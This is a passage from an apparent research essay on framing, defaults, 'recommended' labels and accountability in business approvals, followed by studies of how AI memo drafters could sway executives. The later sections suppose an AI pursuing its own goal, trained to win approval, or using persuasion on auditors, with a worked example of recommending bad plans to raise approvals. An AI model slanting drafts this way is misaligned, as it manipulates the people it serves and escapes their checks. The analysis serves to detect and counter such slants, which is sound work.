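Accountability, in the form of an expected interview, reduced inconsistency by about 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of 15 points. Students who expected the interview also took almost seven minutes longer over the questionnaire. A real-money bonus made no clear difference to inconsistency, which suggests that a bonus and an interview work differently.

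These figures include people who switched in the unusual direction, choosing the gamble under the gain wording and the safe option under the loss wording. Subtracting them from those who switched in the usual direction shows that the loss wording raised the share who gambled by about 24 points in the anonymous groups and 11 points in the interviewed ones. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that accountability makes people consistent than that it weakens the effect of loss wording.

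These results suggest that a board is unlikely to gain much by asking an executive to justify an approval if the executive has read only one wording. The executive can argue thoughtfully for Plan A from the $20 million it keeps without ever considering the $40 million it loses. The pairs of aid economists likewise discussed only one version of the Ebola problem.

### When change creates victims

Accountability can make decisions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable. People who felt accountable were especially unwilling to accept risks from a drug that wasn't yet on sale.

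Participants who had to justify their choices were also more likely to delay the decision or leave it to someone else if a new drug posed a moderate or high risk, although the drug would save many more lives than it took. They thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they were not being careless. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that loss aversion and fear of blame reinforced each other. Approving the drug would harm identifiable people, who could blame whoever approved it.

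A company faces a similar choice if closing a warehouse would eliminate 60 jobs but protect 300 elsewhere. The 60 workers who lose their jobs can name the executive who approved the closure, but few of the 300 will know their jobs were at risk. An executive who must defend the decision in public may ask for another study, which keeps the warehouse open in the meantime.

Tetlock and Boettger don't regard this caution as simply irrational. A regulator may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and an executive may feel a stronger duty to the 60 employees than the number of jobs alone would suggest. The delay is harder to defend when its only purpose is to shift blame to someone else.

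More effort can also lead people to use information they should ignore. In an earlier experiment (*Accountability*, 1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked people to make predictions from useful evidence, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made predictions less decisive, and the effect was stronger when people had to justify their predictions. An executive preparing for every possible question might likewise let three pages of irrelevant background weaken a sound conclusion from one page of sales figures.

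*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which accountability sometimes led account, research and creative staff from several agencies to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An executive who answers to a board, a union and a lender has several such groups to satisfy. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, told Government Executive (2017) that accountability to many parties can cause "analysis paralysis".

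### Politicians who thought about voters

Elected politicians answer to the public, so reminding them of this is a realistic test of accountability. Sheffer's *Supplementary Information for "Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias"* reports how accountability affected 377 members of parliament from Belgium, Canada and Israel who chose between two plans for growth and the deficit. The table shows how many chose whichever plan the experiment presented as existing policy.

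| Politicians | Low accountability | High accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Men (245) | 74% | 62% |
| Women (132) | 60% | 72% |
| All (377) | 69% | 65% |

Overall, accountability had no clear effect, since the 4-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points. But men became less attached to existing policy, and women may have become more attached to it. The difference between the sexes is statistically significant, though the increase among women, taken alone, could be due to chance. The women's results also differed by country. Of the 23 Canadian women, all ten in the high-accountability group chose the status quo, but among the 13 Israeli women the status quo's share fell.

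Sheffer found that women's seats were about as safe as men's, and that adjusting for safety left the result much the same, so it probably isn't explained by women having more to fear from voters. The result needs to be repeated with more women before anyone bases an approval process on it. Among ordinary citizens, 64 percent chose the status quo whether accountability was low or high.

The result is consistent with Tetlock and Boettger, because a choice between 3 and 5 percent growth creates no obvious victims. But it suggests that accountability doesn't generally keep people attached to the status quo.

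Having to justify a decision doesn't always make people cautious, either. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. Wording the options as gains or losses changed how much risk the politicians would take, as it did with members of parliament in other countries. Reminding them that the decision was public and could affect elections made them take more risk, but only if they wanted to run again.

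Sheffer and Loewen's finding suggests that the prospect of losing one's position matters more than the prospect of explaining oneself. A chief executive whose contract is up for renewal might therefore respond differently from one about to retire. People who take more risk could still be just as influenced by the wording, since they could gamble more often under both versions and leave the gap unchanged.

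### A bonus experiment with unreliable data

One experiment seems to match an executive's situation unusually well, but there are strong reasons to distrust it. In *The Effect of Long-Term Bonus Frame and Perceived Justification Pressure*, Hartmann and Hunton describe 99 experienced managers who read about a struggling fingerprint-scanner project. Spending more on quality control would lower this year's return and cost the managers this year's bonus, but could help the project later.

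Some managers read that they could earn a bonus of 30 percent of salary in each of four years. Others read that the company had already put the money for all four bonuses into an account in their name and would take back a year's share whenever the project missed its target. The study also varied "justification pressure". Reports of problems went to the manager and the manager's superior under low pressure, and to other managers as well under high pressure. A separate comparison group had less frequent monitoring.

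Managers rated their willingness to change quality spending from −5 (definitely reduce) to 5 (definitely increase). The table shows the reported averages.

| Bonus wording | Low pressure | High pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.94 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Loss | 3.84 | 1.50 | 2.34 |

Hartmann and Hunton combined this rating with willingness to continue the project to measure what they call risk appetite. Risk appetite averaged 2.77 with the loss wording and 1.55 with the gain wording. It averaged 3.00 under low pressure and 1.40 under high pressure, and the effect of pressure was significantly larger with the loss wording. Taken at face value, the results mean that fear of losing a bonus makes managers more willing to take risks, unless too many colleagues are watching.

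However, Bentley University concluded in 2014 that James Hunton, who had resigned as a professor there in 2012, had fabricated data in two other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). In its report, the university called all of his research there suspect. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions, including a 2010 paper on continuous monitoring and the status quo. Hunton maintained through a lawyer that the data behind at least one retracted paper were valid. The American Accounting Association found no evidence that his co-authors on the papers it retracted knew of any misconduct.

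The bonus experiment was not in either of the two papers in which the university found fabrication, but its working paper contains apparent inconsistencies. Managers in the low-pressure group read that their superior would receive the reports, yet all of them supposedly answered that nobody else would. One passage gives the group's average rating of felt pressure as 4.44, while another gives lower averages, 3.28 and 2.94, for its two halves. These may be drafting errors, but the experiment should carry almost no weight unless other researchers replicate it.

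In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, Hartmann and Slapničar (2014) found that people took more risk under a scheme in which bonuses varied more and could be negative. That scheme changed the possible payments as well as their description, so the result doesn't show that loss wording alone would have the same effect.

### Why a recommendation is easy to defend

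An executive who approves a plan marked "recommended" can tell the board that the analysis supported it, and shares the blame with the drafter if the plan fails. An executive who rejects the recommendation must explain why they overruled three weeks of work after ten minutes of reading, and probably bears the blame alone if the plan they chose instead fails.

Fear of blame can lead an executive to approve the worse plan. Suppose the recommended plan has a 40 percent chance of failing and the alternative has a 30 percent chance, with equal gains if they succeed. The executive loses 10 units of reputation if the recommended plan fails and 30 if they override the recommendation and the alternative fails. The expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units for the recommended plan and 0.3 × 30 = 9 for the alternative. An executive who cares only about blame would override the recommendation only if the alternative's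 chance of failure were below about 13 percent. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because the executive already knows which plan is better.

This account is an inference, because no known experiment has varied both a "recommended" label and accountability among executives. The closest evidence is that judges made more lenient bail decisions after Kentucky's law recommended them. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame, but the study didn't vary how accountable they were. Research on other choices offers indirect support. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* discusses the idea that people torn between two options choose the one that clearly beats a third, because this gives them a reason for their choice. A "recommended" label could give such a reason to an executive torn between Plan A and Plan B.

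A direct test would give executives the $60 million memo with or without the label, and tell half of each group that they will have to explain their choice. If defensibility matters, the label should raise approval more among those who expect to explain. But it could also raise approval less in that group, since an executive expecting hard questions might examine the drafter's reasons more closely and find a flaw.

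The audience would probably also matter. If the chief executive's office wrote the memo, the executive can tell from the "recommended" label what one important member of the audience thinks, which removes one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought. If an AI wrote it and the board distrusts AI, "the system recommended it" may be a poor defense, and the label could make the executive more hesitant to approve the plan.

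## How an AI that drafts strategy memos could use these effects

An AI system that drafts a strategy memo chooses whether to describe a plan by what the company would keep or what it would lose, proposes what happens if nobody objects, and marks one plan as recommended. These choices could favor a plan because the system is pursuing a goal of its own, because somebody trained or prompted it to win approval, or because it passes on a slant from its source material or training data without aiming to.

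### Three routes to the same sentence

Suppose a draft of the competitor memo uses gain wording, which makes the safe Plan A look better. A system with a goal of its own might choose this wording because Plan A would hand more of the firm's work to AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgments of people who audit them. Researchers have published some tests of whether models steer business decisions, but a test designed to provoke such behavior can't show how common it is in ordinary drafting.

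A system trained to win approval doesn't need to prefer either plan, and it would promote Plan B just as readily for a user who wanted it. A division head might ask it for the version the board is most likely to accept, or a software company might train it on records of which memos executives approved. Training on those records rewards whatever wording tends to precede approval, even if nobody involved has heard of prospect theory.

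A slant can also get into the memo unintentionally. If the sales team warns in its report that the firm "will lose $40 million", the system may repeat the phrase.

The finished memo won't show which of these happened. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof of a related point: whoever runs a language model can adjust the probability of each word just before the model produces it, and the right adjustments can make its output match another model's exactly, as long as the first model could have produced the same words. Someone who sees only the output therefore can't tell whether a slant comes from the model or from an adjustment.

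A firm that uses the system can learn more by changing its inputs. If the firm rewrites the sales team's report in gain wording and the draft switches from "loses" to "keeps", the report's wording probably caused the draft's original framing. If the draft still favors the same plan, the firm should check the system's instructions and training.

### When the request changes the advice

Gain and loss wording can affect a model's recommendation as well as the text of its draft. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights, such as whether to make an investment. Each scenario appeared with four probabilities of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. One wording gave the chance of the good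 outcome, another gave the chance that it would not happen, and a third was meant to be neutral. The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

The advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of cases. Complete reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63 percent. In 60 percent of the changes, the advice went from uncertain under gain wording to against the action under loss wording. In another 32 percent, it went from in favor to uncertain. The share of advice that changed ranged from 21.6 percent for one model to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. All seven models are older than today's leading ones.

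Loss wording made the models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people more willing to gamble, probably because the questions differ. In the disease problem, people can avoid the gamble only by accepting a certain loss. Zhang and colleagues asked about taking a single risky action, which sounds worse when the text gives its chance of failure. This is closer to attribute framing, such as saying that a service "lost 10 percent" of its customers.

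The wording of a request could affect what the AI recommends. It may call for more analysis if a product team reports a 40 percent chance of missing its sales target, but write "Launch (recommended)" if the team reports a 60 percent chance of reaching it. Even if the memo states both probabilities, the one-sided request would still influence the executive's decision through the label.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 of the scenarios.

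| What the models received | Advice that differed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| A conversational request | 34.2% |
| An instruction to reason from the underlying probabilities | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities, stated explicitly | 6.7% |

When the models answered the same conversational request more than once, their answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time. Stating both probabilities therefore reduced the effect of wording to about the level of chance variation. Most of the scenarios had no correct answer to check the advice against, so its consistency does not show that it was good.

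Models are also unstable in ways that have little to do with framing. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested models on moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Redescribing a case without changing its facts flipped the decision 28.6 percent of the time on average. But in the main tests, on three small open models, paraphrases with no intended slant flipped about 18 percent of decisions, based on an average of the published figures. Wording that appealed to particular values flipped about 41 percent, compared with 20 percent for paraphrases, while vivid language flipped no more than a paraphrase did.

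Sales pressure in the source material may influence an AI drafter less than one might expect. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested the effect of adding persuasive copy to the description of a fictional brand that competed with a real one, without changing either product. Claims that resembled evidence, such as clinical trials or user testimonials, overcame the models' preference for the real brand 50 to 73 percent of the time. Scarcity, fear of losing out and anchoring did so only 9.6 to 12.9 percent of the time. A real clinical trial would be a good reason to choose a product, so the models responded mostly to claimed facts rather than to wording. A supplier's unchecked claim that "400 hospitals trust us" is therefore probably a greater danger than a phrase like "don't miss out".

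### The same strategy for every firm

Models also tend to favor certain strategies whatever the source material contains. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models to choose between opposed strategies, with 50 runs per model. Nearly all of the models preferred a distinctive product over a cheap standard one, technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them, and long-term results over short-term ones. They call this preference for fashionable ideas over ones that suit the case "trendslop".

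Better prompts did not solve the problem. In more than 15,000 trials with GPT-5, Romasanta and colleagues changed the request, for instance by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. This barely affected answers about distinctive products and helping workers, but it moved answers to the other five questions by 22 percent on average, either toward or away from the fashionable option. Most of that movement came from the order of the options, and swapping the order made the fashionable answer 19 percent less likely. An employee who happens to list Plan A first could therefore affect which plan the system recommends.

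Describing the company in more detail didn't help much either. In another 15,000 trials, covering settings such as startups, banks and nonprofits, it shifted answers by only 11 percent on average. When GPT-5 didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended both, which in the competitor memo would mean paying for Plan A and Plan B at once.

Giving every firm the same answer isn't always wrong, and Romasanta and colleagues had no record of which strategy would have earned more. Long-term investment may be right for most firms. Recommending a distinctive product to almost everyone is harder to justify, since companies such as Walmart and Costco have succeeded by keeping costs low. Romasanta and colleagues think that models repeat what is popular in online business writing, which is plausible, but their trials did not test it.

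### An argument with four premises

The worry about AI drafters rests on four premises:

- Executives rely on the drafts they receive.
- Wording, defaults and labels still influence executives when they read a real draft.
- The system can predict which version will win approval.
- Nobody compares the version the executive read with another one.

If all four are true, a system could change what a firm approves without changing a single fact, and nobody would notice.

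Executives clearly rely on drafts, but how often AI writes them is less certain. The Israeli boards approved almost everything, so better wording could hardly have raised their approval rate. A slanted draft could therefore have more effect earlier, when an executive is still choosing between plans.

The effects are much less certain to hold in real drafts, because the strongest results came from problems that were only a few sentences long and described only one side of the sure option.

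A long memo might also make readers more susceptible by tiring them. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave people classic decision problems after either an easy chat with a bot or a demanding one, such as comparing the fees and ratings of four musical artists. In a version of the disease problem, wording had a weak effect after the easy chat (Cohen's h = 0.21, read much like d) and a strong one after the demanding chat (h = 0.73). But only about 46 people read each version, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is 0.58, slightly more than the difference itself.

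Status quo bias did not depend on the kind of chat. It was strong in a budget problem after both kinds (effect size h of about 0.8), but there was no clear sign of it in an investment problem.

Pilli and Nallur gave language models each participant's background details and chat transcript and asked them to predict that person's choices. Accuracy was mixed, but the models reproduced the overall pattern, including stronger framing effects after demanding chats. That may be enough for an AI drafting memos, because wording that works on most people will raise approvals even if the AI can't predict how a particular executive will react. However, the problems were well known, so the models may have learned the usual answers from published research, which would help less with a memo about a new warehouse. GPT-4 models also predicted better than the newer GPT-5, so general progress in AI doesn't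 guarantee progress at this task.

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how a sender could search for the best wording. In the model, the wording gives the reader a starting belief about the situation. The sender then sends a signal, such as a recommendation, that depends on facts only the sender knows. The reader updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and takes whichever action then looks best.

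Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 proposed plans would succeed. The executive knows this proportion and approves a plan only if it seems at least 50 percent likely to succeed. The drafter knows which plans would succeed and wants as many approvals as possible, so it can recommend all 30 good plans and 30 of the bad ones. A recommended plan then has a 50 percent chance of success, and the executive approves all 60.

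Now suppose optimistic wording raises the executive's starting belief to 40 percent. The executive expects 40 good plans and 60 bad ones, so the drafter can recommend up to two-thirds of the bad ones and still be convincing. But 70 plans are actually bad, so the drafter can recommend about 47 of them. Approvals rise from 60 to 77, and only 39 percent of the approved plans succeed, though the executive still expects 50 percent to.

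The drafter in this example controls both the wording and the recommendations. Choosing the best wording is harder when the pattern of recommendations is fixed. Approval can then depend on whether the wording leaves the executive 51 or 49 percent confident, so a small error in predicting its effect can lose the approval. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with recommendations fixed, even approximating the best starting belief to aim for is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. When the drafter chooses wording and recommendations together, small errors matter little, and a much faster approximation exists.

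These proofs don't prevent a drafter from picking the better of two familiar phrases. The model assumes that the executive knows how often the drafter recommends bad plans, but few executives would know this. It also assumes that wording changes what people believe, whereas in prospect theory wording changes how they value outcomes. The paper's case study was about advertising and used a language model in place of the human reader.

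In most approvals, nobody compares versions of a memo, because the firm normally produces only one and files it. This is also the premise a firm can most easily make false, by asking for a second version before it decides. Finding a slant afterward from approval records is much harder.

### Volume, consistency and learning

Human drafters slant memos too, but their habits differ. Suppose ten people each draft 20 of a firm's 200 proposals a year. Five habitually use wording that raises approval by 5 percentage points, and the other five use wording that lowers it by 5 points. The first group gains about 5 approvals and the second loses about 5, so the firm's total stays the same. If one AI system instead drafts all 200 proposals with the approval-raising habit, the firm approves 0.05 × 200 = 10 more.

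The five-point rise in approval, from 80 to 85 percent, is an assumption, but a modest one. It corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.19, close to the small effect among the Norwegian professionals who read both wordings.

The firm would struggle to notice the change. It would approve about 170 proposals instead of 160, but chance alone typically moves the total by 5 or 6 from year to year. Proposals also get better or worse over time, so a fair test would randomly assign one of two wordings to each proposal. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, the firm would need roughly

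16p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

decisions for each wording. Here p is the base approval rate and d is the shift, not Cohen's d. At 200 decisions a year, the test would take about ten years. A single year's decisions, split evenly, could reliably reveal only a shift of about 16 points.

A system that learns from past approvals can choose between two wordings with far less evidence than it would need to prove that one works better. If it tries each wording on 100 proposals and adopts the one that gets more approvals, it will pick the better one about four times in five. A software company that pools the records of 50 such firms would have 10,000 decisions a year, enough to detect a shift of little more than 2 percentage points in the approval rate. The company could then know how its wording affects approvals, while each of its customers would have too few decisions to find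 out. A chief of staff also learns what an executive likes, but only from a few dozen memos to that one person.

A consistent slant is easier to find in the memos themselves. Suppose the system describes 75 percent of the plans it recommends by what they keep, but only 45 percent of the plans it doesn't recommend. By the same formula, about 43 plans of each kind would be enough to detect the pattern. Finding it would give the firm a reason to look further, but wouldn't prove manipulation, since a drafter may recommend plans because they keep more.

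### Covert persuasion and political opinion

In a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

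Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI is effective at open persuasion. In conversations about British policy, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

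The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, accurate or not. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, also suggests that information matters most. An AI that gave facts without any instruction to persuade worked about as well as the standard version. Only the version that could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly differed from the standard one.

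Changing "keeps" to "loses" adds no claims, so these conversations are weak evidence about framing. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. "Keeps $20 million" fits neither category easily, because it is true and offers no argument. Its influence is covert, though, so the 1-point result gives some reason to worry less about wording than about an openly argued recommendation.

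Openness may also make readers more wary. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a plain label had little effect. But in the conspiracy experiment, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

Studies of political opinion may still be a poor guide to executive approvals. Users of the covert chatbot might rarely have brought up the economic policy, whereas an executive has to read about the plan to decide on it. Many people have also held their political views for years, while an executive may have no opinion of Plan A before opening the memo. And a political opinion has to last until an election to affect a vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had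 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A memo's influence only has to last until the executive signs the approval.

Advice can also change what people do without changing how they understand the subject. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation stayed much the same. A survey of opinions could have missed this effect.

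But executives could be harder to influence than the people in these experiments, because they know their business and can question the drafter.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence about company approvals, because a firm that makes 200 decisions a year couldn't detect a 5-point shift in its approval rate from its records. For the same reason, a modest rise in approvals after a firm adopts an AI drafter isn't evidence that the wording caused it.

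## Approval practices that counter framing and defaults

A firm can rarely prove from its approval records that a memo's wording changed a decision, but it can change what executives read and do before they decide. Each practice in the table targets a particular effect. The times are rough guesses for one decision.

| Practice | Effect it targets | Extra time for the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Give outcomes as both gains and losses | Gain and loss wording | Seconds |
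| Map causes before choosing | Gain and loss wording | Half an hour or more |
| Require an active choice, with notes on both plans | Defaults | Two minutes |
| Record a view before seeing the recommendation | "Recommended" labels | One minute |
| Build a budget from zero | Last year's figures | Hours |
| Score options on criteria fixed in advance | Early overall impressions | An hour or two |

### Giving both outcomes

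A proposal that says Plan A "keeps $20 million and loses $40 million" shows the executive both the gain and the loss wording. "Keeps $20 million and does not keep $40 million" gives the same facts but may not remove the framing effect, because it uses only the gain wording. Druckman's mixed wording removed the effect, whereas DeKay's complete descriptions, which kept the vocabulary of one frame, left part of it in place.

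The two wordings should also appear together. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study that presented two wordings of the same problem a week apart. With that gap, people who enjoy effortful thinking were no more consistent than anyone else, perhaps because they no longer noticed that the problems matched. An executive who reads "keeps" in one memo and "loses" in next week's update may also not notice that both describe the same outcome.

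Reading both wordings doesn't settle the choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that people usually can't merge two frames into one view and instead feel pulled back and forth between them. That may be uncomfortable, but it makes the executive decide the underlying question of how much risk the firm should take.

### The dispute over causal mapping

In causal mapping, a person writes down the factors that are relevant to a decision and draws arrows from causes to effects. A map for the competitor memo might run from the competitor's price to lost customers, then to lower profit and a breach of the firm's loan terms.

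Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues tested mapping in two experiments in *Breaking the frame* (1999). In the first, final-year management students read a detailed strategic problem in positive or negative wording. Some drew a map before choosing and the others afterward. The wording influenced only those who chose before mapping. The second experiment repeated this result with senior managers, using a scenario that closely resembled a dilemma their own organization faced.

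Everyone drew a map, so only the order of the tasks differed. But the people who mapped first had spent longer on the problem before choosing, so the benefit could have come from extra thought rather than from the map. Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, reported that telling undergraduates to think harder was enough to remove the framing effect. They found no framing effect among people with managerial experience. They also argued that the original task was unrealistic, because experienced people tried to avoid risk or create new strategies, and the task captured neither response.

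In *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*, Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) analyzed their critics' data and drew the opposite conclusions. They argued that the data showed their own tasks were realistic enough. They described the critics' alternative as a decision-tree approach, which diagrams choices and chance events, and said it was by no means simpler than mapping. In their analysis, it confused people and failed to remove the framing effect.

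Other research supports Hodgkinson and colleagues' finding that framing affects managers. LeBoeuf and Shafir list several studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and wording strongly influenced the finance executives in Sullivan's survey. But LeBoeuf and Shafir's work also weakens the case for countering framing with extra thought, whether prompted by an instruction or a map. In their experiment, asking students for reasons did not clearly reduce framing effects, and they criticize the 1999 paper for relying on the opinion that effortful thought reduces them.

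Timing could explain part of the conflict. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked for a choice and a rationale together, so students could choose first and then defend their choice, much like the people who mapped after choosing. Wright and Goodwin's complaint about realism also still applies, because participants forced to choose between two plans can't send the memo back. Mapping is promising for a few large decisions, but the evidence for it comes mainly from two experiments by one team. Comparing it with an equal period of unstructured thought would show whether drawing the arrows adds anything.

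### Disclosure and active choice

Telling people that a default is meant to influence them does little to weaken its effect. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, asked 817 online workers to imagine renting an apartment with 14 optional energy-saving upgrades. People kept an average of 11.2 upgrades when the landlord included them by default, and added 5.5 when he left them out. The gap was about the same whether people learned of the default's purpose before or after choosing, even when the landlord admitted he wanted a tax break.

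Across the main experiments, the default effect was as large with disclosure (d = 1.29) as without it (d = 1.16). People who were told the default's purpose in advance considered the landlord more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again. A drafter who explains why Plan A is the default might likewise gain trust without losing influence. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, a study of investment choices, people who received a disclosure thought that whoever set the default endorsed it more strongly.

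A default may also keep influencing people after it is removed. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, studied defaults in hypothetical instructions for end-of-life medical care. According to Carnegie Mellon University, half of the participants learned about the defaults before filling out the form and half afterward, and then everyone answered again with no defaults set. The original defaults still influenced choices about specific treatments, but not people's general preference for comfort, which was already firm. An executive who has read "Plan A proceeds unless you object" may remain influenced by the sentence after it is deleted, so the drafter should leave it out from the start.

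Writing down reasons reduced the influence of defaults more than disclosure did. In another of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, some people first noted why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. Switching the default changed the number of upgrades they chose by 2.4, compared with 4.4 for people who received only a disclosure. Making people wait at least 60 seconds without writing had no effect.

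Judging from the published statistics, about 280 people completed the version with notes and 400 the version without. If the groups started out equal, many people quit when asked to write, and they may have been the ones most likely to accept a default. However, in a further experiment everyone wrote notes, either before or after choosing, and the groups were nearly equal in size. Writing first cut the gap from 3.5 upgrades to 2.0. The notes also had to cover both options, whereas asking people to justify a decision encourages them to argue for only one.

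An active choice means the executive must pick Plan A, Plan B or neither before anything goes ahead. If the executive never answers the competitor memo, neither plan starts and the firm could lose the full $60 million. A firm that requires an active choice therefore also needs a deadline and a person responsible for chasing the answer.

### Recording a view before the recommendation

Executives can write down a provisional choice before learning which plan the drafter recommends. The firm can then compare provisional choices with final decisions to count how often a recommendation changed an executive's mind.

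It is less clear that the practice improves decisions. An executive who has already written "Plan B" may discount good advice, as people with opinions of their own did in Yaniv's studies. Answering first doesn't fully protect against bad advice either, since the dermatology physicians did so and still gave up some correct answers. The practice makes most sense when the executive knows something the drafter doesn't. It also requires a balanced first page, because an executive who has read only "keeps $20 million" will record a view shaped by that wording.

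### Budgets from zero and criteria fixed in advance

In zero-based budgeting, managers justify their whole budget each year instead of only the change from the year before. McKinsey's budget game supports part of this idea, since executives who did not see the old allocation followed the forecasts more closely. But a zero-based budget still lists the units, and people may simply split the money evenly among them. A drafter can counter this by grouping the same units in two ways, such as by product and by region, and asking for an allocation under each. A quicker alternative to zero-based budgeting is to allocate the money from forecasts first, then look at last year's allocation and explain the large differences.

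A board choosing between plans can use the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Its core elements, according to Principus' *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, are to define the assessments in advance, make each one independently from facts, and evaluate the plan as a whole only once they are complete. Kahneman said in an interview reported by NZ Herald that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition". For the competitor memo, the board might ask separate people to assess the profit each plan keeps and loses, its risk of breaching the loan terms and how hard it would be to reverse.

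*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from the book *Noise*, describes a protocol that includes most of the book's strategies for decision hygiene, which are routine steps that reduce error without requiring anyone to identify the error first. The protocol mainly targets noise, or random variation between judgments. Independent scores reduce noise because random errors partly cancel out. They help less with framing, because assessors who have all read "keeps $20 million" may lean the same way.

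Kahneman and colleagues base their case on research into job interviews and compare strategic options to candidates. The comparison is reasonable, although firms get far more chances to learn which scores predict a good hire than which predict a good strategy. Splitting one criterion into two can also slant the result, as it did with job security, so the board should settle the list of criteria before the drafter presents any plans. The board should leave room for exceptions, since process accountability can make people follow rules too closely.

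### Training and warnings

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of these, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 changed how the problem was presented, and 6 did both. None compared the two approaches directly. The review excluded experiments in which the best option depended on a person's attitude to risk, so it offers little guidance on choices like the one between Plan A and Plan B.

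Warnings can work when they concern a specific, known mistake. Fasolo and colleagues describe a warning about a common inventory management error that improved restocking decisions. General warnings have a poorer record. Steffel and colleagues cite a 1982 review by Baruch Fischhoff in which telling people about a bias, or even its direction, did not improve their decisions. Adding "Plan A also loses $40 million" to a memo gives the executive the missing information, which they would have to work out for themselves if the memo only opened with "Beware of framing."

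Training has shown more promise. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a study of 290 graduate business students in Paris. The training was a detective video game lasting 80 to 100 minutes, with feedback on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In a separate class, the students solved an unannounced business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had to decide whether to enter a car race despite possible engine failure. Two charts, read together, showed that failure was almost certain in that day's cold.

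In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8 percent of students who had already played the training game chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of those who had not. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. The journal abstract describes trained students as 19 percent less likely to race, which matches these shares, but the manuscript gives 29 percent.

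Students chose their own training dates, so assignment was not strictly random. To check whether this mattered, Sellier and colleagues compared students who trained within three days before or after the case, and found an even larger gap. The benefit also did not clearly decline after six weeks or more. Training can therefore carry over to a business case that nobody has linked to it, although most trained students still made the worse choice. The study did not test framing or defaults, so it is only a guess that an executive trained to look for contrary evidence might notice the $40 million left out of a memo worded in terms of gains.

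### Using one AI to check another

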